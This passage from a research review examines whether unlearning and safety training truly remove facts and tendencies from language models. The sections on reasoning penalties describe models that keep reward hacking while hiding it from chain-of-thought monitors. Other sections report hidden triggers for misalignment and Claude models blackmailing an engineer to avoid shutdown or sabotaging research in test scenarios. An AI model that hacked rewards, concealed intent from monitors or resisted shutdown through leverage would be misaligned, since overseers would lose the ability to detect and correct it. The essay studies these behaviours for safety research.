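Deeb and Roger's result doesn't explain why training on one fact would revive another. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trace much of the effect to shared sentence templates. They had Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then retrained it on two kinds of harmless questions. Some were about the same ten authors but not their names. Others were requests for different authors' full names, worded almost like the forgotten questions. The table shows how often the model then gave the forgotten names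 in one set of runs. The control is a model retrained without the ten authors.

| Retraining steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same kind of question | Control, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With so few authors, one name can change a figure by about ten points, but the gap between the columns is large and the control produced no names. The retraining questions didn't contain the missing names, so they must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

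Forgotten answers can return because unlearning mainly lowers the likelihood of their opening words. Nearly all of them begin with something like "The full name of the author born in", followed by a name, so training acts on that opening repeatedly. Suppose unlearning lowers a sentence's log-likelihood by 50 nats, 48 from the opening and 2 from the name, making the sentence some 10²¹ times less likely. If retraining on other authors then restores the opening, the name is only about seven times less likely than before unlearning. In the real model, even after heavy unlearning, the name still followed the standard opening about 90% of the time. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions used for unlearning, the names lost likelihood along with the openings, and after enough unlearning the names no longer came back.

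Earlier work had attributed the recovery to shared subject matter instead, partly because the on-topic retraining sets were larger and so gave more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of steps, meaningless Latin filler restored a model's answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about Harry Potter did. They measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, but this overlap may rise merely because a damaged model is writing fluent sentences again. The result for names is more convincing, since fluency alone doesn't enable a model to produce a specific name such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti".

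Safety training, in which the model learned to refuse the questions or say it didn't know, made the names disappear sooner than unlearning did. But almost all the names came back within a few retraining steps. Fewer returned after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO.

### Weights that move back

Large networks are hard to inspect while a behaviour returns, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", and its weights show which neurons detect which clause. The researchers made the network forget one clause and then retrained it only on the others. When they used gradient ascent to remove the clause, it came back within 60 passes through the data in 46% of runs. When they instead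 subtracted the weight change that extra training on the clause would produce, it came back in 83%. A student network that had learned only the other clauses never acquired the missing one through this retraining.

To see how the clause returned, they compared two changes in each neuron's weights for a clause: the change that would undo the erasure, d₀, and the change during retraining, d_f. They split d_f into a part along d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and computed

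$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

For a clause of four variables, a change in a random direction would give a fraction of about 0.42 on average. The measured fractions for forgotten clauses were between 0.97 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining reverses the erasure rather than just disturbing the weights.

That reading may be too strong. The fraction ignores sign, so a network that moved further in the direction of erasure would score just as high, although the clause's return suggests that the movement was mostly backwards. Also, the variables in a clause play interchangeable roles, so any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. This alone would make the two changes nearly parallel. It would help to know the fraction for networks in which the clause did not return.

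### Quick suppression and slow forgetting

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when training continues. Their networks stopped producing the deleted rules early on but could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

Suppression of the deleted rules and loss of the internal representations depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, moving it a distance d takes about d/η steps. If the updates point in random directions, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the same move takes about (d/η)² steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady push three times faster and a random drift nine times faster. Suppression followed the steady-push pattern, and loss of the representations followed the random-drift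 pattern.

Luo and colleagues then changed the loss so that it stopped pushing a token down once its logit was 8 nats below the highest one. The deleted rules levelled off at a low rate instead of becoming ever rarer, but the representations faded exactly as before. In these networks, continuing to lower the likelihood of unwanted output therefore did nothing to remove the representations behind it. Accumulated noise in the updates removed them, and that noise isn't selective in the way a developer would want.

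They saw a similar order of events in a 34-million-parameter model that had learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Retraining on both languages restored its French at once if the English-only phase had been short, but much more slowly if it had been long.

The invented-language experiment also measured how long the deleted rules took to return, though with only one network. Between the two stages, the higher-level rules returned faster than a network with random weights learned them. The simplest rules took longer to return than to learn from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. This happened even while probes could still decode those rules almost perfectly.

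Slow relearning is therefore ambiguous, because either true removal or strong suppression can cause it. *UNO*, for example, compares unlearned image generators with a control retrained without the forgotten class. After 50 updates on that class, the unlearned models of celebrity faces had regained more of it than the control had learned. The unlearned models of handwritten digits had regained less, so they also differed from a model that never saw the data.

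## Does the same hold for tendencies such as cheating, and not only for facts?

Most studies of unlearning test facts, such as birthdays, invented authors and news stories, because facts are easy to score. A question about a birthday has one right answer and a guessing rate that is easy to calculate. If the facts are invented, researchers can also train a control model that never saw them. A tendency such as cheating has no single answer to recover, usually has no known forget set, and doesn't divide into the independent items that Deeb and Roger's retraining test needs.

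A model can also keep the ability to cheat while losing the inclination. Suppose a model cheats at programming by editing the tests meant to check its code. To do that, it needs ordinary knowledge of how tests run. Developers want the model to keep that knowledge, and a model that had never cheated would have it too. So if the model edits the tests when a user tells it to, that shows very little about its inclination. How often it cheats when nobody has asked it to is a better measure. Training could in principle bring that rate to zero and leave every skill intact, just as most human programmers know how to fake a test result but don't do it.

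According to the forum post *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. A model that never cheats in a closely supervised test might therefore still cheat elsewhere.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often shows when a model is about to exploit a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Penalising such reasoning makes the model less likely to write about hacking, but it may not stop the hacking itself.

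Google accidentally made a model less likely to write about hacking in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result in Section 3.4.5.2, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by a relative 61% over the course of training, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

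If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a great improvement, because the vocabulary of hacking shrank by far more than a tenth. The model therefore probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

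In a comparable run without visible reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning changed what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence that the pressure caused the extra hacking, because models can learn to hack more during reinforcement learning anyway. A single pair of runs also can't show how much the figures would vary by chance. The pressure clearly didn't eliminate hacking, though, and Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

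*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in penalising a reasoning model for cheating. The researchers trained the model on programming tasks that it could pass by making the tests exit early or by skipping them. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a small amount of optimisation, the penalty produced more capable agents that cheated less. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intent, so the monitor no longer caught them.

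The optimum of reinforcement learning weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger pressure. This suggests why the amount of pressure matters. Suppose a model starts with 70% honest attempts, 27% openly discussed hacks and 3% silent hacks. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, since some attempts fail. A silent hack earns 1, while a hack mentioned in the reasoning earns 0 because a one-point penalty cancels its reward.

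| β | Honest attempts | Open hacks | Silent hacks | All hacks | All hacks with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 27% | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 10% | 8% | 17% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 1.4% | 24% | 25% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.03% | 70% | 70% | 96% |

Under mild pressure the penalty works, because the model has few silent hacks (ones its reasoning doesn't mention) to use. Under strong pressure it mostly uses silent hacks, because they get the most reward. The penalised model still hacks less than an unpenalised one at every level of pressure, but at a β of 0.1 only about one in 2,400 of its hacks appears in its reasoning. If the grader could detect the hacks themselves and took the point away for silent ones too, hacking would fall to 0.1%.

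The example assumes that the monitor catches every mention of a hack and that the model can already hack silently. Models differ in this ability. Cheng observes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. A given penalty might therefore produce silent hacking sooner in one company's models than in another's. Silent hacking may also become easier without any penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

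### Good behaviour in some settings only

A tendency can also disappear from most prompts while remaining in a few. Earlier work found that training GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code also led it to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers have several remedies for this, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they remove the bad behaviour or only tie it to a particular context.

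One remedy is to dilute the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers trained models on various mixtures of the two and asked them eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions, asking for answers in a Python template that resembled the insecure-code data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | With the Python template |
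|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the training data to 20% did little to reduce bad answers when the template was present. Those answers extended beyond programming and ranged as widely as those of a model trained only on insecure code.

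A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, about ten times its rate without it. But that comparison rests on very few answers, since 0.41% is ten out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models). Dubiński and colleagues count this as conditional misalignment because GPT-4o scored zero without any of this training, but the result could equally mean that the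 later training removed nearly all of the behaviour these questions can detect.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, in the hope that the model will behave normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions with a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. They trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost vanished without the instruction, but with it the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

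Some of these models also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to try that. However, the effect varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only under very similar wording. Inoculation also left less misalignment when the models trained on their own answers or when the training data included written reasoning.

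All these experiments used small, deliberately bad datasets. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats. Misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, with tools and a task to complete. The 70% figure is the worst result among several tests, but the situation is close to the one a developer would face, because the model picked up the tendency by itself and the method used to correct it was standard.

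Preference training can create a tendency that shows up only in one kind of prompt. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests that came with an instruction about form, such as a 50-word limit. Harmful answers were much more common in the copy from just after preference training (DPO) than in the one from just before it. Without the instruction about form, both copies refused, so a safety test of plain harmful requests would have missed the change.

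Goodfire traced much of the change to the preference data. For each pair of answers, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on the preferred answer and on the rejected one, then looked for pairs whose difference resembled the shift from refusing to complying. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, and the request often included detailed instructions on tone and format. So the model had learned to comply directly from the data, which is a simpler cause than the likelihood displacement that made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

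They then repeated DPO without the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs, and harmful answers fell by 63%. The resulting model is close to a retrained control for a tendency. More than a third of the behaviour remained, so either the ranking missed some of the pairs responsible or the tendency had other sources. Removing all the answers written by four of the 20 models that had supplied the data worked better, reducing harmful answers by 84%.

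### Training that carried over to distant tests

Some training also changes a model's behaviour outside the context it was trained in. The best evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down in a fictional scenario. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

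The first dataset consisted of near-copies of the tests and included only transcripts in which the model had behaved well. For a second version, the researchers generated the transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. These transcripts contained more explicit ethical reasoning. A very different dataset consisted of ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

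| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best near-copies with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the model giving advice faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools. In a broader automated audit that resembled neither dataset, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies didn't reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. They therefore regard near-copies as risky, because training on them makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model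 trained partly on near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

They think the original blackmail came from a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an agentic scenario, the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. In one of the scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, much as the insecure-code data had tied bad behaviour partly to a template.

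Other remedies that were very different from the tests also worked. In another set of experiments, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding varied system prompts and tool descriptions to chat-based safety training made scores on the scenarios improve faster, even though the users' requests were unchanged and the tools could not help with them.

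Improvements also generalised in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve results on several benchmarks for the same failure at once, such as the three for privacy violations listed in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A method that exploited the quirks of one benchmark would probably have failed on the others. However, a held-out benchmark for deception is still designed to test deception, so it's less likely to reveal a trigger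 like the fishing trip.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, still judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall impression rather than a measurement, but he works for the company that published the successes and presumably knows about failures too. His view also fits the results from Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious approach, training on good behaviour in near-copies of the test, did worst.

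### What the training targeted, and how varied it was

Google's run and the advice experiment both trained on text that explains what a model is doing, with nearly opposite results. Training in Google's run penalized mentioning a hack but did not reliably penalize carrying one out, so the model could lower the penalty by changing only its words. In the advice experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained on explanations of why an action was right, then measured what the model did. They also switched off the private reasoning stage in these datasets, so the explanations were part of the answer to the user. Their approach could have failed in a similar way, by producing a model that explains ethics well but still blackmails people, but this didn't happen in their scenarios.

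Training on conversations unlike the test did little by itself. Claude drafted each conversation in the advice data and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's principles. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour in the tests was 19%, only slightly below the initial 22%. Models trained on near-copies of the test scenarios with good reasoning scored well on those scenarios but did no better in the broader audit. So the quality of the reasons seems to have driven the scores on the scenarios, while the kind of situation covered by the training seems to have affected how far the improvement spread. The experiment doesn't completely separate the two effects, because the advice data differed from the near-copies in several ways.

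Lack of variety also helps explain the failures. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models and Claude 4 received safety training that consisted mostly of chats, and they still misbehaved when acting as agents. But variety only helps if the good examples cover the context in which the bad behaviour occurs. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the ordinary conversations were diverse enough, but almost everything that looked like a coding task came with an insecure answer. The model could therefore fit all the data by behaving well in conversation and badly around code. Adding secure answers to similar coding tasks might change that, but adding more conversations wouldn't.

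Reward hacking is harder to deal with than blackmail in a fictional scenario, because training itself can reward it. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. They did check that the gains from their documents about Claude's principles survived reinforcement learning, but in environments aimed at harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would continue training on programming tasks with flawed graders, where every successful hack raises the reward, and record how often the model hacks and how often hacking comes up in its reasoning.

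## Which methods come closer to removal, and at what cost?

Training against a fixed list of texts can miss unlisted phrasings, information in the hidden states, and old weights that further training can revive. Some newer methods target these directly, and another avoids the problem by never teaching the model the material. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on facts and skills, so the results are weak evidence about whether the methods would remove behaviours such as cheating or flattery.

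### Training against the model's own likely answers

Li and colleagues, who found that NPO left paraphrases of forgotten answers likely, push those paraphrases down too. Their method, called bootstrapping, has a token form (BS-T) and a sequence form (BS-S). At each position in a listed text, BS-T pushes away from a mixture

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,q$$

where e puts all its weight on the listed token, and q is the model's own distribution over its k most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. At λ = 0 this is gradient ascent.

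By the softmax arithmetic, BS-T weakens the squeezing effect but may not reverse it. In one step of size s, an unlisted token with probability p among the top k has its logit changed by

$$\Delta z = s\,p\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P}\right)$$

where P is the total probability of the top k. The logit falls only if λ is greater than P. Take the earlier example in which A, the listed text, starts at 0.70 and B, its paraphrase, at 0.20. With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, five steps bring A to 0.26 and B to 0.54. Their total falls from 0.90 to 0.80, whereas five steps of gradient ascent raised it to 0.94. In Li and colleagues' experiments the likely alternatives lost probability throughout training, which the link between a text and its paraphrases may explain.

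BS-S samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set. The table compares it with NPO and the retrained control on TOFU. The forgetting score combines four measures, and a higher score means the model retains less.

| Model | Share of authors to forget | NPO | BS-S | Retrained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 10% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
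| Llama, 8 billion | 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

With 10% of the authors to forget, NPO already matched the control on this score, and BS-S's advantage was that it did less damage. In the smallest model, general usefulness was 0.63 after BS-S and 0.58 after NPO, compared with 0.71 for the control. With only 1% to forget, BS-S fell well short of the control in the two larger models. This is worrying because a real deletion request would usually concern a tiny share of a large model's data.

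BS-S cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58% to 54%, while NPO lowered it to 44%. Li and colleagues report no tests with probes or further training.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that checks for leaks as the model changes. It begins with ordinary unlearning. In each later round, the current model answers every forget question several times, and a scorer picks out the answers that reveal the correct information. RULE adds those answers to the forget set and continues training on the larger set. A similar step adds examples to the retain set.

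On TOFU, RULE brought leakage close to zero and scored 0.397 on the retained authors, slightly better than the original model's 0.369. It did less well on news stories, where its leakage score with 16 samples per question was 0.50, against 0.54 for BLUR-NPO and 0.77 for NPO. With a single sample, BLUR-NPO leaked less than RULE.

RULE's leakage on TOFU is so far below the retrained control's that it reveals the unlearning. In single samples, the control, which had never seen the authors, gave the right answer 16.9% of the time and RULE's model 0.1%. If an auditor picked 20 forget questions at random and asked each one once, the control would get all 20 wrong only 2.5% of the time, but RULE's model would do so 98% of the time. The auditor could therefore usually tell the two apart, which rules out removal. An outsider might even use such a test to work out whose data a company had deleted.

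The auditor could then invent new authors with equally guessable details and ask about them. If the model guesses normally about the new authors but almost never gets the deleted ones right, it must still hold information that distinguishes the deleted ones. If it does equally badly on both, it has probably just learned to answer this kind of question badly. The main evidence for RULE comes from sampled answers, so it is unclear how RULE would perform under probes or further training.

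### Training against probes

In the paper that showed how hidden states can hold answers missing from the output, Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It sets up a contest in which probes learn to recover the forgotten text from several layers while the model learns to defeat them. The model's objective is

$$\min_\theta \Big[L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{\ell} \min_{\phi_\ell} L_\ell(\theta, \phi_\ell)\Big]$$

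Here L_f is the NPO loss, L_r is the loss on retained text, and L_ℓ is the error of the probe φ_ℓ at one of m chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, the total loss is lower when even the best probe makes large errors.

PARS made modest gains on TOFU, lowering leak@64 from 0.843 to 0.737, while NPO alone lowered it to 0.759. The retrained control in the leak@k study, which used the same base model and sampling settings, scored 0.565. Relative to that control, PARS removed 38% of the excess leakage and NPO removed 30%. After 75 steps of relearning, models trained with the two methods leaked equally.

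PARS did better on news stories. Relearning raised its score for reproducing articles word for word from 0.9 to 26.8, about half the original model's 56.3. The score for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, rose to 41.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues report a 61% improvement over SAM, but these scores give 35%. Under PARS, the score for retained news knowledge fell from 55.2 to 41.7, much as it did under NPO, and training took about two hours longer.

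PARS may also leave a detectable trace. One of the tests, Min-K%++, measures how many standard deviations the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens fall below the average for the vocabulary. The original model scored −1.8, NPO −3.6 and PARS −104.6. A score this low is probably a sign of suppression, because a model that had never seen the text should not assign its words such extremely low probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, count a lower score as better forgetting, and they give no score for a retrained control.

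After PARS training, a probe at layer 28 no longer recovers the year of the stag party. Layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS trained against, and the probe was the same kind used in training, so a probe of a different design would be a harder test.

Rupa and Andy ran that harder test on their own method, probe-geometry alignment. They pair each memorised text with a paraphrase that the model has not memorised. At each layer d, a linear probe supplies the direction w_d that best separates the two kinds of text, and training shrinks the difference along it:

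$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{N D}\sum_{d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_d \cdot \big[h_d(\text{memorised}_i) - h_d(\text{paraphrase}_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

L_clean is the usual loss on other text, N is the number of pairs, and D is the number of layers. The direction shifts as the model changes, so the probe is refit every 25 steps.

Restricting the penalty to one direction per layer did little damage in Pythia-70M. Each token of the memorised texts became about 26 times less likely on average, while perplexity on other text rose by 13%. Penalising the whole difference between hidden states reduced recall far less for the same loss of ability. The one-direction penalty did much more damage in Mistral-7B, where perplexity doubled for a slightly smaller drop in recall.

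New probes still succeeded when Rupa and Andy gave them the hidden state averaged over all tokens, instead of the last-token state that the training had targeted. A linear probe scored up to 0.955, and the best of eight kinds of probe scored 0.979. When they extended the training to these averages, the linear probe dropped to about chance in the middle layers. A non-linear probe still reached 0.789 there, and probing the final layer still gave 0.929. The extended training raised perplexity by a further 38%. All these scores are rough, because the test used only seven memorised texts.

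A toy example shows how a linear probe can miss information that is still present. Let two hidden numbers each be +1 or −1, and let a text be memorised exactly when they have the same sign. Each number averages zero for both memorised and non-memorised text, so a linear probe trained on them learns nothing. But their product is always +1 for memorised text and −1 for the rest. Training against linear probes can therefore leave the information in a form that those probes can't detect but that an auditor could later find with another kind of probe.

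Rupa and Andy did not test how quickly a model relearns after probe-geometry alignment. A small transformer edited by other methods relearned the secret within three steps when trained directly on it.

### Copying the behaviour into different weights

Information that survives in old weights can't help a model that doesn't have those weights. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even after it matched a clean control's predictions. In another experiment, they suppressed Korean with a standard unlearning method, then trained a new network from random weights to match the unlearned model's next-token probabilities instead of the control's. This copying is called distillation, with the unlearned model as the teacher and the new network as the student.

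The student's loss is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. A small training step moves each of its logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_i \propto p_i^{\text{teacher}} - p_i^{\text{student}}$$

so the teacher can influence the student only through its output probabilities. A fact stored along a direction that the softmax cancels stays behind. The student may still read Korean text during training, but it learns to match the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the words that actually come next. When somebody later trains it on Korean, it has little to build on.

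Distilled students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. Distillation also worked for multiplication and division, though less well when the teacher could still solve more of the forbidden problems. One teacher, unlearned with RMU, still solved 6.8% of them, and its student resisted relearning less than the student of a teacher that solved 1.3%.

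Distillation therefore copies whatever is still present in the model's outputs. The NPO model gave probability 0.18 to the first digit of a price it was trained to forget, so a student distilled from it could learn that price. If RULE's model avoids correct answers, its student would probably avoid them too, since the avoidance also affects the output probabilities.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the old network instead of discarding it:

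$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise at the scale normally used for starting weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight in the damaged network is 40% of its old value plus noise at 6% of that scale. Distillation then repairs the network until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

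Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the damage took longer to repair. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. If the computing ratio held for a $490 million training run like Grok 4's, the method would cost roughly $290 million to $390 million. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would pay little extra to unlearn first.

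The results were less impressive on an existing model. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, Lee and colleagues used an α of only 0.25 and distilled on 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining. Relearning slowed, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think longer distillation would help.

Lee and colleagues measured removal mainly by relearning. We don't yet know whether probes could still find anything in a student that started from random weights. Rupa and Andy probed a distilled student, but it had started from the weights that memorised the secrets, so their result doesn't answer this.

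### Never teaching the material

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about weapons-relevant biology before training began. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then flagged any document containing at least two of those terms. The strict filter deleted every flagged document. A less strict version, used only in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

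The researchers then trained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes harmful material.

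Filtering resists relearning more strongly than the other methods here. But the attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could go much further. People can still teach a filtered model the material, but they have to do more of the teaching themselves because the model retains much less of it to revive.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology in their filtered models. One attack was surprisingly effective at raising these models' scores on multiple-choice questions. It altered their hidden states in a way tuned on 32 sample questions. It failed when the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, so it may have taught them tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but this often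 raised the filtered models' scores.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both trained further and given the abstract. This limitation can be useful if a model runs only on a company's servers, because the company could supply sensitive documents only to trusted users.

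### Why filtering suits knowledge better than tendencies

Filtering training data probably works better for removing specialised knowledge than for removing flattery or deception. Specialised knowledge often appears in a small number of recognisable documents, and a model can't easily work it out without them. Flattery and deception appear in novels, advertisements, emails and news reports, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents that explain a rare laboratory method and five million that contain flattery. A filter that catches 99% of each leaves ten documents on the method and 50,000 containing flattery. The model may not be able to learn the method from ten documents, but it still has more than enough examples to learn flattery.

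A stricter filter would also remove text the model needs. A model that had never read about deception would be bad at spotting a fraudulent email. An unwanted tendency also may not come from documents. A model could learn to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, even if its pretraining data had been carefully filtered.

Filtering can still help when a tendency has an identifiable source, as Goodfire found when it removed preference pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests.

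### The evidence each claim needs

A developer may say that a behaviour is "gone" and mean any of several things. Evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model no longer prints a particular secret | Very low likelihood for the secret and its obvious variants, after many different prompts |
| The behaviour is rare in ordinary use | Enough samples on realistic prompts to support the stated rate |
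| The outputs match those of a model that never learned the material | Scores neither above nor below a retrained control's, question by question and over many samples |
| The hidden states no longer hold the material | Several kinds of probe that the training did not target, at every layer, do no better than on a control, and a reliably wrong probe counts as a success |
| The weights no longer hold the material | The model relearns it at the same speed as a control, over a stated number of steps and tokens, and training on related facts doesn't bring it back |
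| The model can't help even when somebody supplies the material | Tests with the material in the prompt, both alone and after further training |
| A tendency has gone | Tests in settings unlike the training, including work as an agent, repeated after further training that rewards the behaviour |
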